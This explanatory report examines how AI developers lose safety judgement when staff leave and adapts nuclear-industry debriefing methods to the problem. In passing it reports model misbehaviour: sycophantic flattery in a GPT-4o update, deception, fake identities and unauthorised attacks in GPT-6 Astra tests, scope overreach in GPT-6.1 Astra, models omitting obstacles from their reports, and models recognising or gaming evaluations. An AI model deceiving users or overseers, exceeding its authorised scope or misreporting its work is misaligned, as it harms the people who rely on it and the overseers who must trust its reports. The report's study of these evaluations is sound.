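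Closing a team can destroy knowledge even if every member stays at the company. A team's shared standards are what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, and they may not survive once the members stop working together. When OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, all seven members initially stayed at the company, so debriefing only people who resigned would have missed them all. Achiam left about five months after the team closed.

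The reorganisation of Preparedness, whether or not "disbanded" is the right word, raises a related difficulty. Constantin concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI replied that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Specialists may well do better work this way, but someone who used to compare the evidence across subjects, and noticed when one group accepted a weaker test than another, might no longer have a successor.

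### Moving to a rival

Many people who leave one AI developer join another. Zeki found that 25 per cent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Safety staff make similar moves. Leike and Andrea Vallone both went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Dataconomy reports that Vallone had led research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress.

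When someone moves from one AI developer to another, the field keeps much of what they know. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* describes the most sought-after researchers as bringing judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, neither of which an employer can get from papers or code. The public might even gain if someone moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and Anthropic makes better use of their safety research. When someone leaves AI development altogether, no developer can use their skill, although it may still do some good elsewhere. For example, former employees have founded AVERI, an independent auditing organisation.

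The first employer loses the knowledge in either case, and some of it is useless to anyone else. The evaluator's ability to sense when a model has recognised a test might help a rival whose models behave similarly. But her knowledge that one scoring script counts crashes as honest behaviour would not help a rival, because the rival does not use that script.

Movement between companies is also uneven. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. It thought some of this was to be expected, since DeepMind was larger and had more long-serving staff to lose. Even so, a company that loses more engineers to rivals than it gains from them cannot count on those recruits to replace what its leavers knew, and the recruits know nothing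 about its earlier decisions.

Some employers have longer than a normal notice period to question departing staff. Nolan reported in 2025 that DeepMind was holding some researchers to clauses that barred them from joining competitors for six to twelve months, during which it kept paying their salaries but gave them no active work. In those months, a company could in principle ask a former employee about something nobody had explained to their successor.

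Departing staff occasionally return. Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, left OpenAI and co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2026, Axios noted a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop better ones. If OpenAI's growth and exit rates had held steady after she left, at least 70 per cent of its researchers and engineers would have joined since then, and few of them would know to ask her about the safety tests of 2024.

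## What unwritten judgement do AI safety decisions rest on?

AI developers publish rules about which dangers they test for and who approves a release. Staff still have to decide whether a test was sound and how much risk is acceptable, often on grounds that nobody has written down. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update because the measured results looked good, even though some of its expert testers had doubts. It withdrew the update within days.

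### What the written rules leave open

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, came fairly close to a fixed rule. According to GovAI, it set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. People still had to judge whether a model had reached a level and whether the safeguards were adequate. Since February 2026 the company has relied more on Risk Reports, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the old levels in an appendix. Anthropic said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. If he is right, decisions now depend more on the judgement of the people who apply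 the policy.

Those people also have to keep up with revisions. Anthropic put five versions into effect between late February and early July 2026, and the May version changed one of the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Someone who joined in August could read the current threshold but might have to ask a colleague what was wrong with the old one.

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI describes this level as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Testers can count the systems a model breaks into, but they have to decide how many count as "many" and whether the test systems were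 as well protected as a bank's. OpenAI released the model after strengthening its protections, so somebody had to judge that those protections were strong enough.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026, uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. Under the February 2025 version, a model that had reached one of these levels could go on general release only after a governance body in the company had found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The framework left the members of that body to decide what counted as adequate.

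Judgement matters most when results conflict. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 per cent of cases when run without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, then found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that its actions included inventing identities to deceive software developers and posting comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

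Both results could be correct, because the tests put the model in different situations. A person who knew how each test worked could say which was closer to what customers would ask of the model. The model also often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which was a reason to discount the AISI result. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, found the behaviour concerning anyway, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as real. Another specialist might reasonably have given the model's awareness more weight.

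Sometimes there is no outside check. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version of that model's safeguards. OpenAI's own campaigns with outside testers had found that the safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak (a way of getting round safeguards) for cyberattacks. Anyone relying on that finding had to judge how far to trust the company's tests.

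### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of a decision in which staff opinion and measurements disagreed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI recognised that this could be a safety problem, particularly for people who had poor mental health or depended on the model emotionally.

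The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns to produce answers that earn high ratings. OpenAI added a rating based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company thinks the changes together weakened the main rating, which had been limiting sycophancy.

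OpenAI then ran automated tests of the update's skills and behaviour, along with safety tests that could block a launch but dealt mostly with malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of ChatGPT users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Finally, experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". These testers knew OpenAI's written description of good model behaviour well, but the company said the checks also involved "judgment and taste".

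OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and researchers at the company were working on related problems. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

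By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The testers had noticed a real problem but had not identified it as sycophancy. The hands-on tests did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. An interviewer who had asked one of them that week what was wrong might have recorded a complaint about style. Subjects in the syllable experiment that Polanyi cited made a similar mistake.

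The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought that the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. This mistake is easier to see afterwards. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that odd models are common during development, that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one, and that a company may have hundreds of signals to check before a release. An executive who held back every model that made someone uneasy would release very few.

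OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch reviews and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests and other measurements looked good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions and to sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

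### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and the other of reporting its own actions.

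Jackson notes that OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before its annual conference for developers, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. OpenAI's decision to cancel despite this suggests that bad results on tests of behaviour can now stop a launch there, as the company promised in 2025. But in the 2025 sycophancy case, some testers were uneasy even though the measurements were good. The measurements in 2026 were bad, so we can't tell from the cancellation whether OpenAI would now hold back a model on its testers' word alone.

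In the reported remarks, Jain also doesn't say what score would have been good enough. The next release's mixed results make this harder to guess. In November, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI calls this problem blocker deception and discusses it in a section of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

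A rule against releasing any model that did worse than its predecessor on an honesty test would have stopped GPT-6.2 as well as GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat them differently, since the lapses in GPT-6.2 could have been smaller or easier to correct. Somebody had to weigh those reasons, and that person's successor, if they knew only the two outcomes, would have trouble working out which lapses the company will accept in a released model.

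### Five parts of safety judgement

These decisions drew on several abilities, which differ in how far one person can carry them away or hand them over.

| Part of the judgement | Question it helps to answer | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Cues in the evidence | Does anything here look wrong? | Mostly individuals |
| Memory of past anomalies and false alarms | Has this happened before, and did it matter? | Individuals, unless someone kept a record |
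| Knowledge of which tests and people to trust | How much weight does this result or opinion deserve? | Partly individuals, partly the team |
| Where to set the bar | How much risk or doubt is acceptable? | Mostly the group |
| Standing to be heard | Will a warning affect the decision? | The group, which grants it to an individual |

The GPT-4o testers were picking up on cues when the model felt off to them. The evaluator in the invented example relies on cues when she reads transcripts. Two people can learn the same cues by reading transcripts together, but each has to acquire the skill themselves.

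Memory of past anomalies helps a person judge how seriously to take a new warning sign. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of the faulty ones. If they also feel uneasy about 30 per cent of the sound ones, only 23 per cent of the updates that worry them are faulty. If they feel uneasy about just 5 per cent of the sound ones, the share is 64 per cent. An executive should respond very differently in the two cases, but the testers may sound equally worried in both, and the only way to tell the cases apart is to know how earlier worries turned out. OpenAI had released just five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year to May 2025, so even its most experienced testers had few cases to learn from.

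A company can write down much of this memory, but false alarms are easy to forget. People tend to document a fault that delayed a launch, but not an odd result caused by a broken server. If the same result appears two years later, someone who remembers the server can save the team a week of work, but may also wrongly assume that the cause is the same.

The evaluator also knows which tests to trust. She can easily explain that the scoring script counts crashes as honest behaviour. Her knowledge about people is more awkward to share, because it includes opinions about which colleague raises the alarm too often and which manager understates bad news. She may be unwilling to put these opinions on record, and some may be unfair. The team shares some of this knowledge, because its members have learned from working together whose doubts to follow up.

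Setting the safety bar for a release is a decision about values as well as evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its model most capable of cyberattacks. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" with that release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Test scores alone can't determine how cautious to be, because that also depends on what the company thinks it owes the public and what it fears from competitors. A departing employee can describe where the bar was in past decisions, but she cannot set it for her former colleagues.

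Standing comes from a person's record and position, and from how colleagues see her, so it is not a form of knowledge. The GPT-4o testers had enough standing for their doubts to reach decision-makers, but not enough for them to outweigh good numbers. OpenAI later promised to block launches on qualitative signals, which gave the testers' job more authority. A new tester would inherit that authority, but not a predecessor's reputation for having been right. If the evaluator records her doubts about her score before leaving, her successor can play the recording in a meeting, but the evaluator won't be there to answer a sceptical executive's questions.

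### How far do experts agree?

Debriefing someone about her judgement makes most sense if other competent people would recognise it as good. The best available evidence comes from Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), whose test, *TASTE*, measures whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. To build the test, they first had to find out how far human researchers agreed.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience, and gave them 135 proposals that an AI model had written in response to 45 questions. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked whether each researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

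Researchers' preferences matched the other pair's 53 per cent of the time before discussion and 49 per cent afterwards, both close to chance. When researchers said after discussion that they were strongly confident, which happened in fewer than one comparison in five, the match was 68 per cent. Talking to a colleague seems to have done more to show people which of their opinions were solid than to bring them to the same view, although the strongly confident group contained only 65 comparisons.

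For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the better proposal at least two points above the other. That left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent based only on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Claude Fable 5, the best AI model in the original study, matched the chosen answers 60 per cent of the time, and the other models did about as well as chance.

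Because people would agree half the time by guessing, these percentages make the amount of shared judgement look larger than it is. Suppose researchers have a common view on a fraction *s* of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. They will then agree on a fraction

A = s + (1 − s)/2

which gives s = 2A − 1. With A at 77 per cent, *s* is 54 per cent, so the researchers share a view on little more than half of pairs that the study had selected for being clear. With A at 53 per cent, before any discussion or selection, *s* is only 6 per cent. Real researchers do not toss coins, but the calculation gives a sense of scale.

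The study probably understates what a close team shares. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, and a reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that six minutes each was not enough for a considered opinion. The researchers came from a fellowship programme and an independent research centre, and sometimes judged work outside their own field. Colleagues who have argued over the same model for a year would have more in common. Choosing between research proposals also differs from deciding whether a test result is believable, because the second question may have a definite answer that someone can check.

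Judging by the recorded discussions, about 37 per cent of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, did not know of earlier work, or found the text or the question unclear. A conversation can often settle these. Another 44 per cent arose because people had different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, or weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality differently. A debrief could record a leaver's expectations and the weights she uses, but her successor might still disagree with them.

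In other kinds of research, experts can check their judgement against results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at choosing experiments for eight AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 human experts on each task. Skill at choosing experiments is easier to teach and test than judgement about safety, because a bad choice soon produces a poor result. A safety researcher who misjudges a danger may wait years to find out, or never find out if the danger does not arise.

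A debrief with one safety researcher would therefore often record a view that an equally experienced colleague does not share, and it would be a mistake to treat that view as settled in the field. But losing one person would matter less if everyone agreed, since any colleague could supply the same opinion. When a departing researcher has doubts that nobody else shares, she is worth hearing partly for that reason, provided the interviewer records why she has them and how confident she remains after someone has challenged her.

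### Should safety decisions depend on unwritten judgement at all?

One objection is that a company should not try to preserve this kind of judgement because it should not rely on it. If a release depends on what a few people sense about a model, outsiders cannot check the decision, and executives under commercial pressure can convince themselves of the answer they want. A threshold fixed in advance is harder to dispute just before a launch. The nuclear-style safeguards that David Robinson called for when he left OpenAI include layers of backup, so that a single human mistake cannot cause a disaster. Jackson objects to private companies making these decisions at all and wants governments to assess models before release.

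Much of this is right. The evaluator's distrust of her score should have become a written rule long before she resigned. For instance, her team could have agreed that a result is void if more than a tenth of the runs crash. A new employee could apply that rule on their first day.

But a rule about scores is only as reliable as the tests that produce them. A rule to release any model that altered the log in fewer than 1 per cent of runs would have passed the evaluator's model on its false score. Somebody had to look at the runs and notice the crashes. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, argued in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to do what people expected of them. It quoted that year's International AI Safety Report, which warned that companies were deploying models faster than anyone could evaluate the risks. Tests have multiplied since then, and OpenAI's *GPT-6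 Astra System Card* (2026) covers dozens.

But the same document has a section on "metagaming", which roughly means a model reasoning about how people are assessing it. Such reasoning can make a good score misleading, and someone has to notice when it does.

Developers also tend to write rules after failures. OpenAI wrote its test of authorised scope after the Hugging Face incident, and added sycophancy to its launch reviews after the GPT-4o update. In both cases, people first had to recognise and describe a kind of misbehaviour that existing launch tests had missed, and colleagues could then turn that description into a test. This work is ongoing because each new model may misbehave in a way that nobody has yet described.

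Giving the decision to a government would remove the commercial pressure, but officials would face the same conflicting results. Kirk and his colleagues at AISI had to judge how seriously to take attacks by a model that suspected it was in a simulation.

A company can still limit the harm from bad judgement by letting staff doubts stop a release that has passed every test, but not letting staff confidence override a failed test. OpenAI's 2025 promise covers the first of these rules. With these rules, some sound models would have to wait while people investigated false alarms. Staff would also need a way to discard faulty tests, since a broken script could otherwise block a safe model indefinitely. That would again require someone who knew which tests to trust.

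## How are experts debriefed before they leave?

The most detailed published procedures for debriefing experts come from nuclear power stations and weapons laboratories, where a generation of engineers was nearing retirement in the 1990s. Their programmes follow much the same steps: managers choose whom to interview, an interviewer prepares and holds several sessions, someone writes them up, the expert corrects the write-up, and the organisation files it for later staff. An AI developer could copy most of this at modest cost. Choosing whom to interview is harder to copy, because nuclear managers often know years ahead who will leave.

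### Scoring every employee

*Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2006) describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the American government, selected people at its nuclear plants. An IAEA report of the same name offered the method to other countries that year, and the IAEA updated it in 2017. Managers give every employee two scores from 1 to 5. The attrition factor reflects how soon the person is likely to leave, and the position factor reflects how hard it would be to replace their knowledge.

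| Score | Attrition factor: expected departure | Position factor: the person's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | "Critical and unique", undocumented, no replacement ready, three to five years to train one |
| 4 | Third year | Critical, with some documentation or duplication elsewhere, two to four years to train |
| 3 | Fourth year | Important, but documented or known to others on site, one to two years to train |
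| 2 | Fifth year | Covered by current procedures or not critical, less than a year to train |
| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common, with recruits readily available |

Managers then multiply the two:

total risk factor = attrition factor × position factor

A total of 20 to 25 requires immediate action, including a written plan for keeping the person's knowledge, which often involves an interview. For 16 to 19, managers plan how and when to replace the person. For 10 to 15, they think ahead about recruitment and training, and for 9 or below they need only consider what the job involves and whether to refill it. *Case Study on Knowledge Loss Risk Assessment* (Kosilov, 2011) sets out all 25 combinations in a grid, and only three reach 20 (5 × 5, 5 × 4 and 4 × 5). Someone with a position factor of 3 can score at most 15, even on their last day at work.

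In November 2003, managers at TVA's Sequoyah plant put ten people in the top band, and an internal consultant interviewed all ten. Two retired after the plant had carried out its plans for keeping their knowledge, and four dropped to a lower band because they put off retiring. By the time of Boyles's account, 4 of the plant's 851 employees were in the top band and 699 were in the bottom band.

The IAEA advises a plant's managers to review the position factors together, because department heads tend to give high performers the top score. An excellent engineer may have colleagues who know the same things, so good performance is not a reason for a high score. Kosilov contrasts two TVA specialists who represented the company on industry bodies. One was the only person at the company who could work out why a cable had failed. The other, an expert on vibration and fatigue in structures, had two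 peers with most of the same knowledge. Losing the cable specialist would probably have done more harm.

### Someone who may leave next month

This method would have missed the evaluator in the invented example. Before she resigned, her manager would have estimated her leaving date from her age and length of service, as the IAEA allows, and given her an attrition factor of 1. Her test has some documentation and she learned the job in 18 months, which suggests a position factor of 3 and a total of 3. Once she gave notice, her attrition factor would have risen to 5 and her total to 15, still too low for immediate action.

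She is the only person who knows about the 340 crashes, and she has not written them down. Both facts are grounds for a position factor of 5, but her manager does not know about the crashes, so he cannot include them in her score. The method works best when managers already know roughly what each expert knows, as they might after working with them for twenty years.

The training times also count against her, because hardly anyone at a fast-growing AI developer has been there long enough to spend three to five years learning a job. *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations* (Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues, 2009) replaced the number of years with "extensive training", which would suit an AI developer better. The IAEA's 2017 version still specifies three to five years.

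The attrition factor made more sense at Sequoyah than it would at an AI developer. In the plant's figures for the 2005 financial year, some of which were forecasts, 45 of 62 departures were retirements, 12 were transfers and 5 had other causes. An AI developer can predict that people will leave but not which ones, so a manager can't use the forecast to decide whom to interview. If each member of an eight-person team has an 18 per cent chance of leaving within a year, as SignalFire's figures suggest for OpenAI, the chance of losing at least one of them is 1 − 0.82⁸, or about 80 per cent.

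The IAEA partly deals with this problem by advising plants to prepare a plan for anyone with a position factor of 5, whatever their expected leaving date, since they may also resign or be promoted. *Knowledge Loss Risk Management*, Eskom's 2023 standard for its Koeberg nuclear station in South Africa, goes further and requires an interview with anyone who has a total of at least 11 or a position factor of at least 3. Eskom's position factor only goes up to 4, and someone with a 2 cannot get a total above 10, so the rule about totals never adds anyone to the list. The standard therefore requires an interview with everyone whose position factor is 3 or 4, and the leaving date affects only how urgently managers must act.

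Even Eskom's rule might miss the evaluator. If her manager thought her knowledge was vital but believed a recruit could learn the job in one to two years, her position factor on Eskom's grid would be 2.

An AI developer could adapt the method by scoring pieces of knowledge instead of people. TVA already had a worksheet for doing this after an interview. Each item gets a 1, 3 or 5 for importance, rarity and difficulty of recovery, and its score is the product of the three. The fault in the scoring script would get 5 for importance, because a release could depend on the script's output, and 5 for rarity. It makes sense to rate the difficulty of recovering the knowledge after the evaluator leaves, since the aim is to decide what to save before then. She could write the fault down in ten minutes this week, but after she leaves, someone would have to suspect the script before anyone looked for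 the fault. Difficulty would therefore also get 5, giving the maximum score of 125.

Scoring items also avoids confusing an important job with rare knowledge. When the South Ukraine nuclear plant tried the IAEA's method, its staff concluded that someone in a critical post may know nothing unusual, while someone in a less critical post may know something vital. Reactor operators needed the programme less than expected because they had detailed procedures and thorough training. Technical support departments needed it more, because individual experts there looked after particular systems without clear procedures. A team that designs new tests for each model is probably more like those departments than like the reactor operators.

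### Preparing for the interview

The company has to get a list of what the evaluator knows from her before it can score that knowledge. The IAEA provides a form for employees to complete as soon as they give notice. It covers their meetings, unfinished actions, powers of approval, contacts in other departments and any skills that would be hard to replace. Employees then describe up to five major tasks in more detail.

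This takes much less time than a series of interviews, but the IAEA warns that some steps may be so ingrained that the employee does not recognise them as critical. If an employee has died or been dismissed, the supervisor fills in as much as possible, though the evaluator's supervisor would leave out the crashes. The United Nations' end-of-assignment reports suit short postings because senior staff write them alone, but they have a similar weakness because nobody is there to ask follow-up questions.

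An interviewer can use the form to decide what to read. Miller and Henderson (2015), in *Knowledge Management*, describe how staff at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, chose an interviewer or a small panel after a preliminary meeting. At Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, working groups asked experts for documents in advance and agreed goals and a timetable with them. The groups also drew a first concept map, a diagram of how the main ideas in the expert's field relate.

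An interviewer who prepared for the evaluator's interview by looking at her raw results would see that only 60 of the 400 runs had finished, and could ask her why the score counted the rest.

Preparation also includes giving the expert a reason to take part. ČEZ, which runs the Czech Republic's nuclear plants, offers its experts language lessons, trips to international conferences and an annual prize for the best written account of their experience. An evaluator who starts at a rival next month has less to gain from these rewards than someone who is staying. However, the IAEA also found that people share knowledge because they like being recognised as experts or feel it is right.

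### Seven hours with a weapons engineer

The best-documented interviews come from Sandia's Knowledge Preservation Project. In a plan for the 1998 financial year, Sandia National Laboratories said its engineers had always passed on their skills by working with new people on weapon development and tests. But the laboratory had not developed a complete weapon system for ten years, and few new people were joining the programme. The American Institute of Physics' *Physics Today Describes Effort to Save Craft of Nuclear Weaponry* (1994) reported that formal taping had begun that summer. The project first covered technical details, but soon also covered the culture in which engineers had made their decisions.

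Sandia National Laboratories' *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge* describes the project about two years after it began. By then the team had videotaped about 350 hours of interviews with about 50 weapons engineers, an average of seven hours each, and had identified another 150 people to interview. Sessions lasted two hours, and one person could be interviewed for up to 20 hours in total. The team occasionally brought eight or nine speakers together in front of an audience to discuss a whole weapon system.

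Keith Johnstone, one of the two weapons engineers who conceived the project, moderated the sessions, usually with one or two of the expert's colleagues present. He said the interaction between the expert and colleagues was very important because viewers could watch people design things and solve problems. He wanted to find out why engineers had made their choices, what had failed, and what might have worked with better supporting technology. Design drawings rarely explain why engineers rejected the other options.

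A later film project at Sandia showed why the interviewer needs to know the work. In Sandia Lab News' *Cold War Warriors*, the video producer Myra Buteau described making a documentary from 100 hours of interviews with 44 people who had carried out nuclear tests. She did some interviews herself, but Al Chabai, who had worked in the testing programme for decades, did most of them. Buteau said she "just didn't have the knowledge to ask the questions that he knew to ask".

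The same would be true of an interview with the evaluator. If she said that her score looked too clean, a personnel officer might just write that down, but another evaluator would ask what she had expected to see or how many runs had finished.

An insider may also fail to ask about things that both people take for granted. If the evaluator builds her test from untidy old project folders, a colleague who does the same might not think to ask about it. South Ukraine had a psychologist moderate its interviews, and Rosatom's working groups typically included a psychologist, a knowledge manager and a computing specialist. An AI developer might sensibly pair an evaluator from another team, who can follow the technical answers, with someone who has interviewing skills and is willing to ask basic questions.

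### What interviewers ask

Koeberg's list has 37 questions, which interviewers may change as they like. The IAEA's list has separate sections on tasks, facts and recognising patterns. The IAEA tells experts that some questions overlap on purpose, so that an item missed under one heading may come up under another. It also asks them to keep their first answers general, because the aim at this stage is a list of topics that managers can rank by importance. The interviewer comes back later for the details.

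These questions, in shortened form, show what the lists might draw from the evaluator.

| Question | List | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is most likely to go wrong, and how do you handle it? | Eskom | Sessions crash before the model reaches the log |
| Which shortcuts would be useful to others? | Eskom | Build the test from old project folders |
| Whom do you ask for expert advice? | Eskom | A colleague whose objections are usually right |
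| What looks like a fault but is actually routine? | IAEA | A strange result that appears when a server restarts |
| If you had one day left, what would you tell your replacement? | IAEA | Repair the scoring script before the next model arrives |

An expert's answer about shortcuts would document the untidy folders, and asking about routine faults could preserve what the expert remembers about past false alarms.

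Both lists suit people who look after equipment, and neither asks directly about results that look good but should not be trusted. An AI developer should add a question about these, such as "Which of our reassuring results do you trust least?" The evaluator could answer that in a sentence. Direct questions will not draw out everything she knows, and interviewers have other techniques for the rest.

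### From the recording to the file

Sandia transcribed each tape and linked the transcript to the video so that engineers could search it. Other programmes edited much more heavily. *Preserving Nuclear Grade Knowledge* (Lange 2008) describes a related one that the contractor Honeywell ran for the American weapons complex. Staff first mapped a manufacturing process step by step and listed the shots they needed. A crew of about four then filmed for a few days, and editors spent weeks cutting the material into clips of one to five minutes. By 2008 the programme had recorded more than 100 processes.

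Film makes sense for showing how a technician handles a delicate part. Much of an evaluator's work happens on a screen, so recording her screen and voice as she goes through some transcripts would probably work as well and wouldn't require a film crew.

The expert should check the write-up, because the writer may misunderstand an answer or make a tentative remark sound certain. At Rosatom, experts reviewed the finished training module, and the working group then gathered whatever was missing. An AI developer's write-up should preserve how confident the evaluator was. For example, "The script counts crashes as honest behaviour" is a fact that a colleague can check, but "this model seems to know when it is in a test" is an opinion that may turn out to be wrong.

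Koeberg recommends a written report as the main product. Each department keeps its reports and risk register in a controlled-access store open to the relevant managers, and reviews the register every year. Restricting access protects candid remarks, but it could keep a report from people who need it. If another team at the AI developer had borrowed the evaluator's scoring script, they would not see a warning about it in a report kept in her department's folder.

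Sometimes the most useful result of a debrief is fixing the problem the expert describes. TVA's options for handling a piece of knowledge include writing it down, training someone, finding another source of expertise, and what Boyles calls "Engineer It Out", which means changing the equipment or process so that nobody needs the knowledge. Once the evaluator has explained the crashes, somebody should fix the script and correct the score of 0.5 per cent. A recording would still help explain why the old figure was wrong.

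Other knowledge takes much longer to pass on. One of the Sequoyah plans concerned a mechanical engineer who used piping-analysis software unique to the plant. Boyles reports that a replacement with an engineering degree could become proficient in about six months, but would need at least two years on the job to answer urgent questions quickly. The plan included courses, mentoring, practice tasks under the engineer's direction, and a reference library that the engineer would compile. The plant drew up the plan in November 2003 and completed it in early 2006. The interview identified what to pass on, but most of the transfer happened through more than two years of working together, which is impossible when an employee leaves after a few weeks' notice.

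### Counting interviews and plans

The IAEA suggests that plants track the number of interviews they hold, the share of at-risk experts they have interviewed, and the number of visits to the database. They can also rate the quality of experts' written reports from 1 to 5. Its example of success is a plant that fulfils more than 80 per cent of its plans.

The published results are mostly counts. Kozloduy, a Bulgarian plant, assessed 225 employees and assigned measures for 58 of them, 5 of whom needed urgent action. Rosatom's pilot in five research organisations identified more than 300 people with critical knowledge and produced nine training modules. Palo Verde, in Arizona, had 10 high-risk employees out of 2,441 in 2009 and 20 out of 2,254 in 2013. These figures show that the organisations carried out the procedure selectively, but not whether debriefs helped successors make better decisions.

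Palo Verde comes closest to reporting a benefit. The plant started its knowledge programme when it was performing poorly, and between 2008 and 2013 it improved enough to earn an "excellent" rating from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American industry's own inspection body. The IAEA's case study credits the programme with helping. But a plant in trouble with its regulator probably changes many things at once, and the case study does not compare Palo Verde with similar plants that had no such programme.

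Boyles and colleagues include safety among the measures managers should review, but report no safety results. They also call implementation "often the weak link". A company could fulfil 80 per cent of its plans and still have no plan for an evaluator because its managers never thought she needed one.

### What one debrief costs

These programmes report how long they recorded people, but not how long staff spent preparing, correcting transcripts or checking the results, so the estimate below uses assumed figures for those tasks. It covers three two-hour sessions, a little less than Sandia's average, with the evaluator, her successor, one colleague and an interviewer in the room. Speech-recognition software produces the first transcript.

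| Task | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| The evaluator fills in a form about her work | 2 |
| She, her manager and the interviewer meet for an hour to plan | 3 |
| The interviewer reads her documents and recent results | 6 |
| Four people attend six hours of sessions | 24 |
| Someone corrects the transcript | 6 |
| The interviewer writes the report | 9 |
| The evaluator checks it | 3 |
| The successor tries to run the test from it | 4 |
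| Someone files it and sets the access rules | 2 |
| Total | 59 |

The evaluator herself would spend 12 hours on this, which she could fit into two weeks' notice. If the sessions last T hours in all, and the transcript, report and checking grow in proportion, the total is

H = 17 + 7T

staff hours. Sandia's average of seven hours per person would take 66 staff hours, and its maximum of 20 would take 157, or about four working weeks for one person. The assumed figures could easily be wrong by half, but even then a debrief would cost little compared with training a new evaluator.

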